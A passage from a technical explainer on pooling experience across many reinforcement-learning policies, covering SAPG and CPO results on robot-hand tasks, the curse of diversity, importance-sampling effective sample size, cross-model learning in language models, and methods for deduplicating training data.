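where *A* estimates how much better the action was than the leader's usual choice, *c* is PPO's limit, and "clip" keeps *r* between the two bounds. If μ is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, the leader gains nothing from making a good action more likely once *r* passes 0.55, which is a 10% increase.

All six policies share one large network, and a list of 16 or 32 learned numbers identifies which policy the network is running. The followers, but not the leader, can also receive a bonus for randomness. Follower *i* adds i × λ times the entropy of its action distribution to its objective, so with λ = 0.005 the five coefficients range from 0.005 to 0.025. Followers with the largest coefficients try many unusual actions, while the others stay closer to what already works.

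Singla and colleagues compared SAPG with three other methods. The first was PPO with a single policy in all the environments. The second was population-based training, which also runs six policies in separate blocks but gives each one different settings and periodically replaces the worst policies with altered copies of the best. Its policies never learn from one another's data. The third was parallel Q-learning, an off-policy method that varies the exploration noise across environments, much as Ape-X does. The team ran each experiment five times, collecting about 20 billion steps per run. The scores below are average rewards for the first two tasks and average successes per episode for the others.

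| Task | PPO | Population-based training | Parallel Q-learning | SAPG, no entropy bonus | SAPG, bonus of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a cube, Allegro hand | 10,100 | 7,280 | 10,100 | 12,300 | 9,140 |
| Turning a cube, Shadow hand | 10,700 | 10,100 | 12,800 | 11,700 | 12,800 |
| Lifting an object to a target | 1.25 | 31.9 | 2.73 | 35.7 | 33.4 |
| Throwing an object into a bucket | 16.8 | 19.2 | 2.62 | 23.7 | 18.7 |
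| Lifting and turning an object | 2.85 | 23.2 | 1.66 | 33.2 | 38.6 |
| Lifting and turning with two arms | 1.73 | 14.5 | not reported | not reported | 28.6 |

With the better of its two settings, SAPG had the highest score on every task except turning a cube with the Shadow hand, where it tied with parallel Q-learning. Its advantage over population-based training ranged from 12% on the lifting task to about 100% with two arms. All methods used the same number of steps, so the gains did not come from extra experience.

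### Diversity or better settings?

SAPG's advantage depends partly on tuning the entropy bonus, which encourages random actions, for each task. With a bonus of 0.005 on every task, it would have scored below PPO on the Allegro hand and below population-based training on throwing. SAPG did best with no bonus on three of the six tasks. Even without a bonus, followers differ because each has its own identifying numbers and learns from its own data.

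On the lifting task, much of PPO's poor performance seems to have had little to do with repeated data. PPO managed about one success per episode, while population-based training reached 32 without sharing any records between policies. Sharing records raised that only to 36. Population-based training adjusts its settings during training, including how heavily it weights different parts of the reward, so PPO may have failed mainly because its fixed settings were wrong.

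In the rerun described above, Beukman and colleagues corrected one such setting, the number of records per learning step. Each round produces 393,216 records, which SAPG's experiments split into only four learning steps per pass through the data, compared with 24 under the simulator's default. The correction reduced SAPG's lead over PPO but did not eliminate it.

The ranking of SAPG and population-based training also differs between studies. Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison as a baseline for their own method in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*. SAPG scored 5.1 on the two-arm task and population-based training scored 26.4, roughly the reverse of the original result. Population-based training also beat SAPG on the Allegro hand.

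Extra parameters probably don't explain SAPG's gains, because each additional policy adds at most 32 to a shared network. The strongest evidence for diversity comes from a variant in which every policy learned from all the others' records. It had the same number of policies and the same data but did significantly worse on every task. Singla and colleagues suggest that training on the same records made the policies similar, so SAPG did little more than PPO. But the variant also exposed all six policies, not only the leader, to the extra noise of reweighted records, so the result doesn't settle whether diversity explains the gains.

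Too much borrowed data can also hurt the leader. When the leader used all the followers' records instead of a fifth of them, its scores on the two cube-turning tasks fell markedly. On the task of lifting and turning an object, it learned faster at first but ended with a lower score. Singla and colleagues suspect that the followers' records help early, when they may contain successes the leader would have missed, but later drown out the leader's own more relevant data.

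By two measures, SAPG visited more varied states than PPO. The first test compressed batches of visited states into a few numbers and checked how well the originals could be recovered, on the reasoning that varied states are harder to compress. SAPG's states were harder to recover, and a second test with small neural networks gave the same result. But a robot that has learned to lift and turn an object will see more kinds of state than one that keeps fumbling, so the extra variety could be a result of better learning rather than its cause.

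### Rewarding the whole pool for its spread

SAPG's objective does not account for how much the policies' data overlap. De Paola and colleagues' agents explore without any reward and try only to maximise the entropy of their pooled visits, which grows when each agent ranges widely and when the agents visit different places.

In each step of training, every agent plays one episode in its own copy of the environment. The algorithm counts how often the group as a whole visited each state and computes the entropy *H* of those pooled visits. Agent *i*, whose policy has parameters θᵢ, then adjusts them in the direction

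H × Σₜ ∇ log πᵢ(aₜ | sₜ)

where the sum runs over the steps of its own episode. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the actions it took more likely, so after averaging over many episodes, each agent learns to repeat the actions that accompanied a high group entropy. The agents need to exchange only their visit counts.

Suppose two agents start in a corridor between two rooms and each take eight steps without revisiting any cell. If both follow the same path, they visit eight cells twice each, and the entropy of their pooled visits, excluding the starting cell, is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If one goes left and the other right, they visit 16 cells once each and score 4 bits. Once one agent happens to favour the left room, the other gets a higher score for going right, so the two specialise without anyone assigning them a room.

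Every agent receives the same score, so an agent that only copied another still gets credit if a third agent found something new. With more agents, each one's choices account for a smaller part of the score, which makes the score a noisier signal for that agent. De Paola and colleagues averaged over 40 joint episodes per update, but used at most six agents.

The test worlds had 43 cells and four possible moves. One consisted of two rooms joined by a corridor and the other was a maze, and each had a version in which moves did not always have the intended effect. Episodes lasted 8 steps in the rooms and 10 in the maze. The experiments compared groups of two, four and six agents with a single policy that trained on the same objective and played as many episodes as the whole group. The groups consistently reached higher entropy and visited more cells.

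Since the amount of data was equal, the advantage came from having separate policies. A single policy can vary its route only by chance. Even if it could store six routes and drew one at random for each episode, six episodes would cover only about four of them on average. Six specialised agents, each with a fixed role, cover all six.

Adding agents helped less and less. De Paola and colleagues attribute this to the small worlds, where the agents' paths soon overlap. In the two rooms, six agents make 48 moves in total, which is more than the number of cells.

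The team next tested whether the varied data were useful for learning a task later. They collected one episode from each trained agent, chose one cell as the goal, and relabelled the records with a reward of 1 for reaching that cell and 0 otherwise. They then trained a new learner on these records by Q-learning, without letting it gather more data. They repeated this with every cell as the goal. The learner reached far more of the goals with data from the group than with data from the single policy or from random movement.

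This shows that one set of varied records can serve many tasks that nobody had in mind when the agents collected it. But it adds less to the evidence on entropy than it might seem to. In a world this small, a learner can usually reach a goal only if the records contain a route to it, so the test largely measures coverage again.

### From 43 cells to a thousand simulated ants

Counting visits works only if agents return to the same states. A simulated robot's state is a list of positions, speeds and forces, and it practically never repeats exactly. De Paola, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *K-Myriad*, therefore estimate entropy from distances. For each state in the pool, they find the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is large, few states lie nearby, so the region is thinly explored. Apart from constants, the estimate is

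H ≈ average over all states of d × ln(distance to the k-th nearest neighbour)

where *d* is the number of dimensions of the state. The neighbour may come from another agent's episode, so an agent gains by moving away from its own earlier states and from everyone else's.

Storing a separate network for every agent would take too much memory, so K-Myriad processes the state with one shared network and gives each policy its own small output network, called a head. One pass through the shared network yields actions for all the policies.

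The main tests used 1,000 simulated four-legged robots, called ants, in open terrain, a maze, a landscape of pyramids and a set of caves. The team compared populations of 1, 10 and 50 policies. Each population collected 1,000 episodes per update, so a single policy learned from all 1,000, each of 10 policies from 100, and each of 50 from 20.

In this setup, the best number of policies depended on the terrain. Where the ants could move freely, the single policy reached the highest pooled entropy, with 10 policies close behind and 50 learning more slowly. In the pyramids and caves, 50 policies reached higher entropy with less experience. De Paola, Mutti and colleagues attribute the single policy's lead on open ground to its larger batch per update, which gives a more precise estimate of how to change the policy. When they raised the total number of episodes for 10 policies, entropy and coverage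 improved, which supports this explanation.

Larger differences between policies did not by themselves predict a gain. The team used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to estimate how much each policy's visited states differed from those of the others.

| Environment | Average divergence, 10 policies | Average divergence, 50 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Open terrain | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| Maze | 0.60 | 1.02 |
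| Pyramids | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Caves | 0.88 | 1.04 |

Fifty policies differed most from one another on open terrain, where a single policy did better than they did. A single policy can probably spread across open ground by moving in random directions, but getting over steps and through caves may require specific ways of moving that one policy can't easily combine.

These results also make it less likely that the extra output networks explain the gains. If more parameters were enough, 50 output networks should have helped on open ground too. Comparing the population with a single policy that has an equally large network would test this more directly in the caves, where the population did better.

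The final experiment used the trained population as a starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning. The ant now had to reach a goal and earned a reward of 1 only when it came close enough. The team tried each of the 50 heads on the task, kept the one that succeeded most often and continued training it with PPO in 300 environments. They compared this with starting from a single policy trained to maximise entropy or from random networks.

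Both kinds of pretraining clearly beat the random start, from which the ant had to learn to walk before it could look for the goal. The chosen head learned fastest because it already tended to go near the goal, but it ended up only about as good as the single pretrained policy. Choosing the head also requires trial episodes with the goal's reward, which the single policy doesn't need. PPO then continued from that head alone, so the other 49 policies helped only by making it more likely that one of the 50 suited the goal.

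## When does diversity make pooled experience harder to learn from?

Diversity makes pooled experience harder to learn from when the agents' policies differ so much that most of the pool consists of choices a given learner would not make. Suppose one copy of the coding agent favours editing the build configuration, while all the others favour reinstalling the library. That copy can learn almost nothing about whether its own edits work from a thousand records of reinstalling, though the records would be much more useful to a copy that often reinstalls. Copies that follow the same policy avoid this problem, because every record shows a choice that any of them might have made.

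### Learning from another agent's choices

A Q-learning agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward, and some of its estimates are too high. An agent that collects its own data tends to correct these errors, because it takes the overrated action, gets a poor result and lowers the estimate. If it learns from the data of another agent that seldom takes that action, it has little data with which to correct the estimate, and it will keep choosing the action whenever it acts for itself.

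If the agent kept a separate estimate for every state and action, enough records of each action would remove the error. But a neural network computes all its estimates from the same weights, so training on common actions also changes the estimates for rare ones, sometimes raising them.

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) isolated this effect by training agents in pairs on Atari games. The active agent plays and learns from its own experience. The passive agent has the same kind of network with different random starting weights and trains on the same batches in the same order, but has no influence on what the active agent does. The passive agents generally did far worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents in a pair preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over 57 games.

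Some obvious explanations did not account for most of the gap between the passive and active agents. Q-learning computes its training targets partly from the learner's own estimates, so errors can compound, but giving the passive agent targets from the active agent's network closed only a small part of the gap. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse. The gap also didn't depend on the agents having different starting weights. In another experiment, the team copied a partly trained agent, froze the original's policy, and let the copy continue learning from the original's play. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games, even though the two agents were identical when the copy was made.

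The passive agent came closer to the active agent's level when the active agent made more random moves, which made the data more varied. The gap also shrank a great deal when 10 to 20% of the passive agent's training records came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that learn a model of how the environment responds to each action. Across 31 tasks, passive agents, which train on data collected by an active agent, generally did worse than active ones, even though the environment's response doesn't depend on who is acting. In some tasks the gap remained large even when the passive agent used an exact copy of the active agent's model at every step of training, so errors in the model were only part of the cause. Letting the passive agent collect about 10% of the data itself restored its performance.

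### Ten agents with one memory

When a population shares all its data, each member learns partly from experience that other members collected. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, trained groups of ten agents, each with its own network, on 55 Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. One agent played each episode and all ten learned from the data, so only about a tenth of each agent's training data came from its own play. In most of the Atari games and three of the four robot tasks, the members of the group did worse than a single agent that learned from the same total amount of experience.

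Lin and colleagues call this loss the curse of diversity. Earlier studies missed it because they often reported only the group's joint performance. In testing, the ten agents vote on every move in a game, or average their actions in a robot task. Voting raised scores in almost every game and in many cases made up for the whole loss. In most games where the voting group beat the single agent, its members playing alone did significantly worse than the single agent. The group's advantage in those games therefore came mostly from voting, not from better exploration. Someone who trains ten agents with different settings to keep the best one gets no benefit from the vote.

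Ten agents also collect different data from one agent, which might have explained the loss. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues adapted the paired design. An active and a passive agent share one memory and train on identical batches, but the active agent plays 90% of the episodes and the passive agent 10%. This is equivalent to a group of ten in which nine members are identical. Like a member of a diverse group of ten, the passive agent produces a tenth of the records it learns from.

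The passive agent did much worse than the active one, although both had identical data. This gap was about as large as the gap between a single agent and a member of a diverse group, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games. This strongly suggests that learning from other agents' choices is enough to cause the drop in performance.

The control can't be used to tell whether wider coverage helps or hurts, because both agents saw the same states and actions. Lin and colleagues think wider coverage probably helped a great deal. Members of the diverse groups did better than the passive agents in the control, even though learning from nine different policies instead of one was probably harder. In the robot tasks, the performance loss was also smaller in the diverse groups than in the control. Lin and colleagues leave a rigorous test to future work.

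### Attempts to remove the loss

A larger memory narrowed the gap in two of the robot tasks, but one robot still lagged. The gap mostly remained in the four Atari games tested. Training fewer agents or having them share layers of one network made them more alike, which improved the individual agents but reduced the benefit of voting.

Lin and colleagues also had each agent draw at least half of its training records from its own play. This didn't help, probably because each agent reused the same few records more often without gaining new ones, much like storing each Ape-X record eight times. Drawing half of the records from the agent's own play did close the gap in Ostrovski and colleagues' experiment, but there the passive agent had been filling a separate memory with its own play.

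The most successful remedy was an extra learning task. Each agent's network has lower layers that process the state and a final layer that turns the result into value estimates. Lin and colleagues gave each agent nine more final layers, each of which learned the value estimates of one of the other agents. The agent never acts on these extra outputs. They are meant to improve the lower layers, so that the network generalises better to actions with few records, while keeping the ten agents different enough for voting to work.

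The additional layers increased the Atari networks' parameter count by at most 5%. On a simulated humanoid with a small memory, they cut the gap between the single agent and the group's members from roughly 3,000 points to around 500. With voting, groups with these layers had the best overall results on both the games and the robot tasks. Two other extra learning tasks brought no clear improvement, so the choice of extra task seems to matter.

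### How much reweighted records are worth

The learners above use other agents' records without correcting for who produced them. SAPG's leader instead weights each follower record by the leader's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the follower's. If the policies differ a lot, a few records get most of the weight.

The importance-sampling effective sample size measures how much this costs. Divide each weight *w* by the sum of all the weights, so that the results, w̃, add up to 1. Then

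importance-sampling effective sample size = 1 / Σᵢ w̃ᵢ²

If ten records have equal weight, each w̃ is 0.1, the squares add up to 0.1, and the effective sample size is 10.

Suppose a follower reinstalls the library 90% of the time and tries a compiler flag 10% of the time, while the leader reinstalls 45% of the time and tries the flag 55% of the time. In ten typical follower records, nine are reinstallations, each with weight 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5, and one is an attempt with the flag, with weight 0.55 / 0.1 = 5.5. Dividing by the total weight of 10 gives normalised weights of 0.05 and 0.55. Their squares add up to 9 × 0.0025 + 0.3025 = 0.325, so the effective sample size is 1 / 0.325, or about 3.1. The leader's estimate depends mostly on the single attempt with the flag, which may have been lucky.

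Small differences between policies add up when an action has many parts. If two policies draw their actions from bell curves of the same width whose centres are *D* standard deviations apart, the share of records that effectively counts is about e^(−D²) when there are many records. This is 78% at *D* = 0.5, 37% at *D* = 1 and 1.8% at *D* = 2. For a robot arm and hand with 23 joints, a difference of only 0.4 standard deviations in each joint makes *D* about 1.9 and reduces the share to 2.5%.

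Followers identical to the leader would give the largest possible effective sample size but contribute no new behaviour, so a high effective sample size is not a goal in itself.

### Keeping the followers close to the leader

Coupled Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Shitanda and colleagues developed from SAPG, limits how far the followers can move from the leader. Their theoretical argument starts with *r*, the weight that a follower's record gets. Averaged over the follower's actions, its distance from 1 satisfies

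average of |1 − r| ≤ √(2 × KL(follower ‖ leader))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. In the compiler example, the average distance is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.9. The divergence is 0.45, so the bound is 0.95.

Shitanda and colleagues also prove that weights far from 1 on average must have a high variance, which lowers the effective sample size. PPO also clips more of its updates when the weights are far from 1, which can bias the direction of learning.

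These results favor a small divergence, but a small divergence doesn't guarantee that the records will be useful, because a few enormous weights can do great damage without changing the average much. Suppose the leader takes some action once in a hundred times and the follower once in a million, and they otherwise act alike. The divergence is only about 0.01, yet a very large set of follower records is worth about 1% of its size. Whether such cases matter in practice has to be measured.

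In CPO, each follower looks for the policy that is best by its own estimates while staying within a set divergence from the leader. The exact solution is proportional to

leader's probability of the action × exp(A / λ)

where *A* is the follower's estimate of how much better the action is than usual, and λ is a constant. The follower thus starts from the leader's behaviour and shifts towards actions that look good to it. In practice, CPO keeps SAPG's training objective for the followers and adds a term that trains them to repeat the leader's recorded actions, with more emphasis on those that turned out well. This acts as a pull towards the leader and not as a strict limit.

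Pulling every follower towards the leader also pulls the followers towards one another. To counteract this, another network predicts from a state and an action which of the six policies produced them. Followers, but not the leader, get a higher reward when the network can identify them easily.

Shitanda and colleagues ran every method five times on SAPG's robot-hand tasks, using the same number of environments and steps as Singla and colleagues. The table gives average rewards for the two cube-turning tasks and average successes for the others.

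| Task | PPO | SAPG | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a cube, Allegro hand | 10,400 | 12,000 | 14,400 |
| Turning a cube, Shadow hand | 10,700 | 12,900 | 13,800 |
| Lifting an object to a target | 0.8 | 37.2 | 37.4 |
| Throwing an object into a bucket | 15.7 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| Lifting and turning an object | 1.0 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| Lifting and turning with two arms | 1.4 | 5.1 | 35.3 |

CPO beat SAPG on four tasks and roughly matched it on lifting and throwing. In many tasks it reached SAPG's final score in about half as many steps. Its extra calculations made training take about 24% longer for the same number of steps, or 52% longer with the reward that keeps followers apart.

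The measured effective sample sizes support this explanation. A quarter of the way through training, the effective sample size of the combined records from SAPG's leader and followers was 2.2% of their actual number on the Shadow-hand task and 11% on lifting and turning one object. With CPO, it was between 72% and 94%, depending on the strength of the pull. The leader collects a sixth of the records (about 17%), and their weights are close to 1, so by this measure SAPG's full pool was less useful to the leader than its own records alone. Several of SAPG's followers had drifted far from the leader on these two tasks, but not on the separate lifting task, where CPO brought no gain.

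The reward for staying apart contributed little. Removing it barely changed the results on the two cube-turning tasks, while removing the pull towards the leader clearly hurt them. With or without the reward, the guessing network ended up doing no better than chance. In the main experiments, Shitanda and colleagues set the reward's weight to zero in eight of their ten tasks, including the last four in the table. CPO's gains thus come from limiting diversity, and the followers stayed different enough without the reward.

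The size of CPO's lead over SAPG may also depend on tuning, because both methods used the number of records per learning step that Beukman and colleagues had found to limit SAPG's performance.

### Is there a best distance between policies?

These results suggest that moderate diversity works best when policies learn from one another's records. PPO, with one policy, did worst on five of the six tasks. SAPG also did worse when all its policies learned from each other's records, which may have made them too similar. At the other extreme, SAPG's followers sometimes drifted so far from the leader that it could hardly use their data. CPO, whose diversity falls between these extremes, did best overall.

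Still, nobody has measured performance across the full range of pull strengths. Shitanda and colleagues tried four strengths on two tasks, and all four beat SAPG, but none was strong enough to show when followers become too similar to be useful. The best distance between policies also depends on the task. On two simple walking tasks, population-based training learned fastest, and its policies are free to differ because they never share records.

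Widely scattered data can also be good for passive learners. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the active agent collected data with a policy rewarded only for exploring, and separately trained a second policy on the task. Passive agents that learned from these data generally did better at the task than that second policy, and in some tasks they matched an agent that had collected data for that task. Exploratory data are more likely to include whatever actions a passive learner comes to favour. But on two hard tasks, running on four legs and picking up and placing an object, purely exploratory data were much worse than task data. For the running task, a mixture of the two rewards worked better than the task reward alone.

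Agents with different goals may even supply varied data without deliberately exploring. *Exploration via Exploitation* (2026) analyses this theoretically for *personalised* learning, in which each agent has its own reward. When the rewards differ enough, the same error in the estimated model of the environment pushes different agents towards different actions, so the group keeps covering all the states and actions. In one of the cases analysed, this requires every agent to have some chance of reaching every reachable state, which is a strong condition in a large environment.

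### Sharing only what the learner lacks

Language models that train on one another's attempts have the same difficulty. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has a model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none scores above average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

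A problem that one model fails repeatedly may be solved by another. In *Learning Beyond What You Sample*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained two small models separately on mathematics. SmolLM3 solved 47.9% of the problems that Qwen3 had failed in all eight attempts, and Qwen3 solved 18.7% of those that SmolLM3 had failed in all eight.

Using all of another model's attempts often hurts learning, though. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, trained two Qwen models together, and pooling all their attempts lowered average accuracy. Their analysis attributes this to a factor of 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how much two policies differ. This is the same loss as before, because the importance-sampling effective sample size of a large pool is its number of records divided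 by this factor. When a learner received just one correct solution, and only after all its own attempts had failed, both models stayed at or above their solo accuracy almost throughout training. The comparison used only one training run per method.

Jang and colleagues tested three pairs of models, with each model learning from the other. In five of the six cases, an earlier method that reuses the partner's attempts broadly did worse than training alone, by up to 4.2 percentage points. Their own method, GRAFT, borrows attempts only for problems on which the learner has failed every time and the partner has both succeeded and failed. It then compares the typical probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the learner and the partner assign to each borrowed attempt. GRAFT drops the attempt if the learner's probability is 80% of the partner's or less. Otherwise, it weights the attempt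 by the ratio of the learner's probability to the partner's, capped at 1.

All six models improved, by 2.1 points on average. SmolLM3 benefited from learning from Qwen3 only with the weighting. Its average score over five mathematics benchmarks was 37.1% with the weighting and 28.7% without it, compared with 32.6% on its own. SmolLM3 needed a partner that could solve problems it couldn't, but it gained only from solutions it was already fairly likely to write itself.

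## Can duplicates be removed after the experience has been collected?

An operator can remove most duplicates after collection, which saves storage and training time. This also lets all the copies follow one policy, which keeps their records easy to learn from. But the operator has already spent compute on the runs that produced the duplicates, and filtering can't add actions that no copy tried. Careless filtering also discards useful information, because how many times something happened often matters.

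### Finding the duplicates

Most of the methods come from preparing text to train language models. *CuratorKIT* (2026) presents a toolkit for this work, with separate filters for records that are identical, nearly identical or the same in meaning.

The filter for identical records uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code and different texts almost never share one, so the filter only has to look for repeated codes. Which records count as identical depends on which parts of them go into the code. Including the time of day would stop any two records from matching, just as a random session number makes every state look new. If the code leaves out the outcome, the one run in which a fix failed looks the same as the 999 in which it worked, and the filter will probably delete it. For groups of attempts in GRPO, the toolkit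 computes the code from the problem and all the responses, so two groups match only if every response does.

The standard method for finding nearly identical records is MinHash. It cuts each record into overlapping fragments, three characters long by default in CuratorKIT. The similarity of two records is the number of fragments they share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, "port 8080" and "port 8081" have seven fragments each and share six, so their similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. To avoid storing all the fragments, MinHash hashes them and keeps only the smallest value for each record. Every fragment in the two records is equally likely to produce the smallest value overall, and the records' smallest values match only if that fragment is in both. The chance of a match therefore equals the similarity. With 128 hash functions, each record gets a signature of 128 numbers,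 and the fraction that match estimates the similarity.

Comparing every pair of signatures would still take about 500 billion comparisons for a million records. The program therefore splits each signature into bands, for example 16 bands of eight numbers, and compares two records only if they match on every number in at least one band. For records with similarity *s*, the chance of being compared is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁶, which is 99% at a similarity of 0.85 and 6% at 0.5. CuratorKIT's default threshold for a duplicate is 0.85.

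Neither method detects paraphrases. Semantic deduplication uses a neural network to turn each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for records with similar content. Abbas and colleagues published a version for very large datasets, SemDeDup, in 2023. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes how NVIDIA adopted the approach to prepare training videos. NVIDIA sorted the embeddings into 10,000 clusters, measured distances only within each cluster, and kept the highest-resolution video from each set of duplicates. This removed about 30% of the data. For a million records in equal clusters, comparing only within clusters would take about 50 million comparisons instead of 500 billion, but it misses duplicates that fall into different clusters.

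The similarity threshold for removing duplicates is hard to choose. *CuraWeb* (2026) found clusters of web pages in which up to 99.96% of the documents were duplicates, but a fixed cutoff, such as a similarity of 0.95, also removed valuable technical documents that only resembled one another. Its filter instead uses a weighted vote for documents with similarities between 0.90 and 1, which keeps more of them.

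### What repeated text does to a language model

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence appears more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on such data copied over 1% of their unprompted output word for word from it. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that deduplication reduces memorisation, but noted that any filter efficient enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some duplicates.

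*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez et al., 2022) showed that repeating a small part of the training text does the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan et al., 2026) reran the experiment with modern training budgets. In each run, 90% of the text was new and 10% came from a pool of repeated documents. The largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst when a pool of 4.5 million tokens was repeated about 155 times. It performed no better than a model trained only on new text with 67% of the computing power.

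The repeats used a tenth of the computing power but did as much harm as losing about a third of it. Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that a model of limited size fits the repeated documents at the expense of everything else, and they reproduced the pattern in a simple linear regression. The estimate of a third depends on a curve fitted to six runs, so they regard the peak at intermediate counts as the more reliable finding.

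Those repeats were exact copies, which are the easiest to remove. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied documents with the same meaning by comparing how a document and its translation would each change a model's weights. In small models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from unrelated documents, but in more capable models they increasingly pointed in the same direction.

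Suppose that a pool contains *K* equally common meanings, and that the changes from two versions of the same meaning have a correlation of ρ. Kazdan and colleagues show that *n* documents then have an effective sample size of

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1) / K)

This is the earlier formula for correlated runs, with *r* equal to ρ/K, because two randomly chosen documents have the same meaning with probability 1/*K*. With 1,000 meanings, 10,000 documents are equivalent to about 5,000 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, but only about 1,700 if ρ is 0.5. A filter that removes enough duplicates for a small model may therefore leave too many for a large one. In their training experiments, Kazdan and colleagues used exact repeats to represent documents with the same meaning, because they couldn't train models large enough to treat paraphrases as duplicates.

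### Keeping track of how common things are

Removing duplicates also changes the proportions of the remaining data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that small models trained on a deduplicated version of C4 did worse on ordinary C4 than models trained on the ordinary version. One explanation is that the models trained on deduplicated text assigned too little probability to repeated passages. But Lee and colleagues had found overlap between training and test text in standard datasets, so the models trained on ordinary C4 may have done better because their training data included part of the test text.

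Prioritised replay deals with this problem by keeping every record and changing how often the learner looks at each one. Ape-X, the system with hundreds of actors, used it to choose records from its shared memory. The priority *p* of a record is usually the size of the learner's prediction error on it, plus a small constant so that no record drops out entirely. Record *i* is then drawn with probability

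P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

where α sets how strongly the priorities count. At α = 0, all records are equally likely.

Suppose a fix has repaired the build nine times and failed once, and the learner correctly predicts a 90% success rate. Its error is 0.1 on each success and 0.9 on the failure. With α = 1, the learner draws the failure half the time, although it is only a tenth of the records. Without a correction, the estimate would settle at 75%.

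*Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which introduced the method, corrects the bias by multiplying each record's influence by

wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

where *N* is the number of records, and then dividing all the weights by the largest. With β = 1, each success in the example gets a weight of 1 and the failure a weight of 1/9, so the estimate stays at 90%. The learner still studies the failure often, but in small steps. In practice, β starts low and reaches 1 only at the end of training. The method substantially improved scores in most of 57 Atari games. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts it to language models.

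A large prediction error doesn't always mean there is something to learn, though. A software test that fails at random keeps producing large errors however often the learner studies it, so the learner keeps returning to it when it could be studying other records.

### Attempts that differ only on the surface

When language models learn by reinforcement learning, generating the attempts takes much of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured it at 49% of a training step's time, and 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. Discarding duplicate attempts before the update can therefore shorten only the rest of the step.

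Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ExToken*, tested such a filter on a simulated robot. In each round, they collected 1,024 attempts, discarded the half that most resembled the others and trained on the remaining 512. This worked as well as training on all 1,024 and much better than collecting only 512. The discarded attempts would therefore have taught the policy very little, but the robot still had to perform them. The attempts also became steadily more alike during training.

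Kong and colleagues' main method makes the attempts differ from the start. They sorted human demonstrations into six groups by similarity, taught the policy a label for each group, and varied the label between attempts. With 512 attempts per round, average success over four sets of tasks was 98.2%, compared with 96.8% for ordinary training. On the set with the longest tasks, it was 97.8% versus 95.2%.

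Written solutions are harder to filter, because two attempts can use different words and still teach the model the same thing. *SALT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised the number of attempts per problem from 2 to 256, but the strength of the combined update grew less than proportionally and levelled off. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the group's average, so the scores add up to zero and anything the attempts all share cancels out. If four correct and four incorrect solutions begin with the same steps, the update teaches the model nothing about those steps.

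SALT leaves the attempts unchanged but adjusts how much each one counts in the update. It separates the directions that dominate a batch from the less common ones, which it takes only from attempts that scored above average. This raised accuracy in 39 of 40 comparisons, usually by one to four percentage points, so the pool still contained some of the lost information.

Removing duplicates can't recover what the model never wrote. If training cuts the probability of a rare step from 10% to 1%, the chance that at least one of eight attempts includes it falls from 57% to 8%. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) describes how training concentrates probability on the most likely choice in this way. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found the same loss of variety in final answers, most of all on problems the model had not yet solved. The trained model solved problems faster than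 the original at first, but eventually had solved fewer with the same number of attempts.

Avoiding duplicates can take less computing power than removing them later. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 5 attempts per problem with 64. The model learned more from each problem with 64, but 5 gave comparable results with a fraction of the computing power. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a system that attempts each problem in stages and stops once it has a correct answer. If every attempt fails, it replaces one with a correct answer from an earlier round, if there is one. The method in *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) also reuses earlier attempts, and it typically needed about 30% as many new ones as DAPO, a variant of GRPO that generates more attempts than it trains on.

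### Cars that report only the unusual

Fleets of cars produce far more repetition than any of these systems, since most driving is uneventful. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the driverless-taxi company Waymo searches its driving logs for rare situations. Software has already labelled the vehicles, people and lanes in the logs. Rules based on these labels, together with language models that can interpret images, pick out events such as a car cutting in or furniture lying on the road. The search kept 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original miles.

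The reviewers could tell how much ordinary driving the search had let through, but not how many rare events it had missed. Waymo keeps a large database of logs, so it can search them again with better rules.

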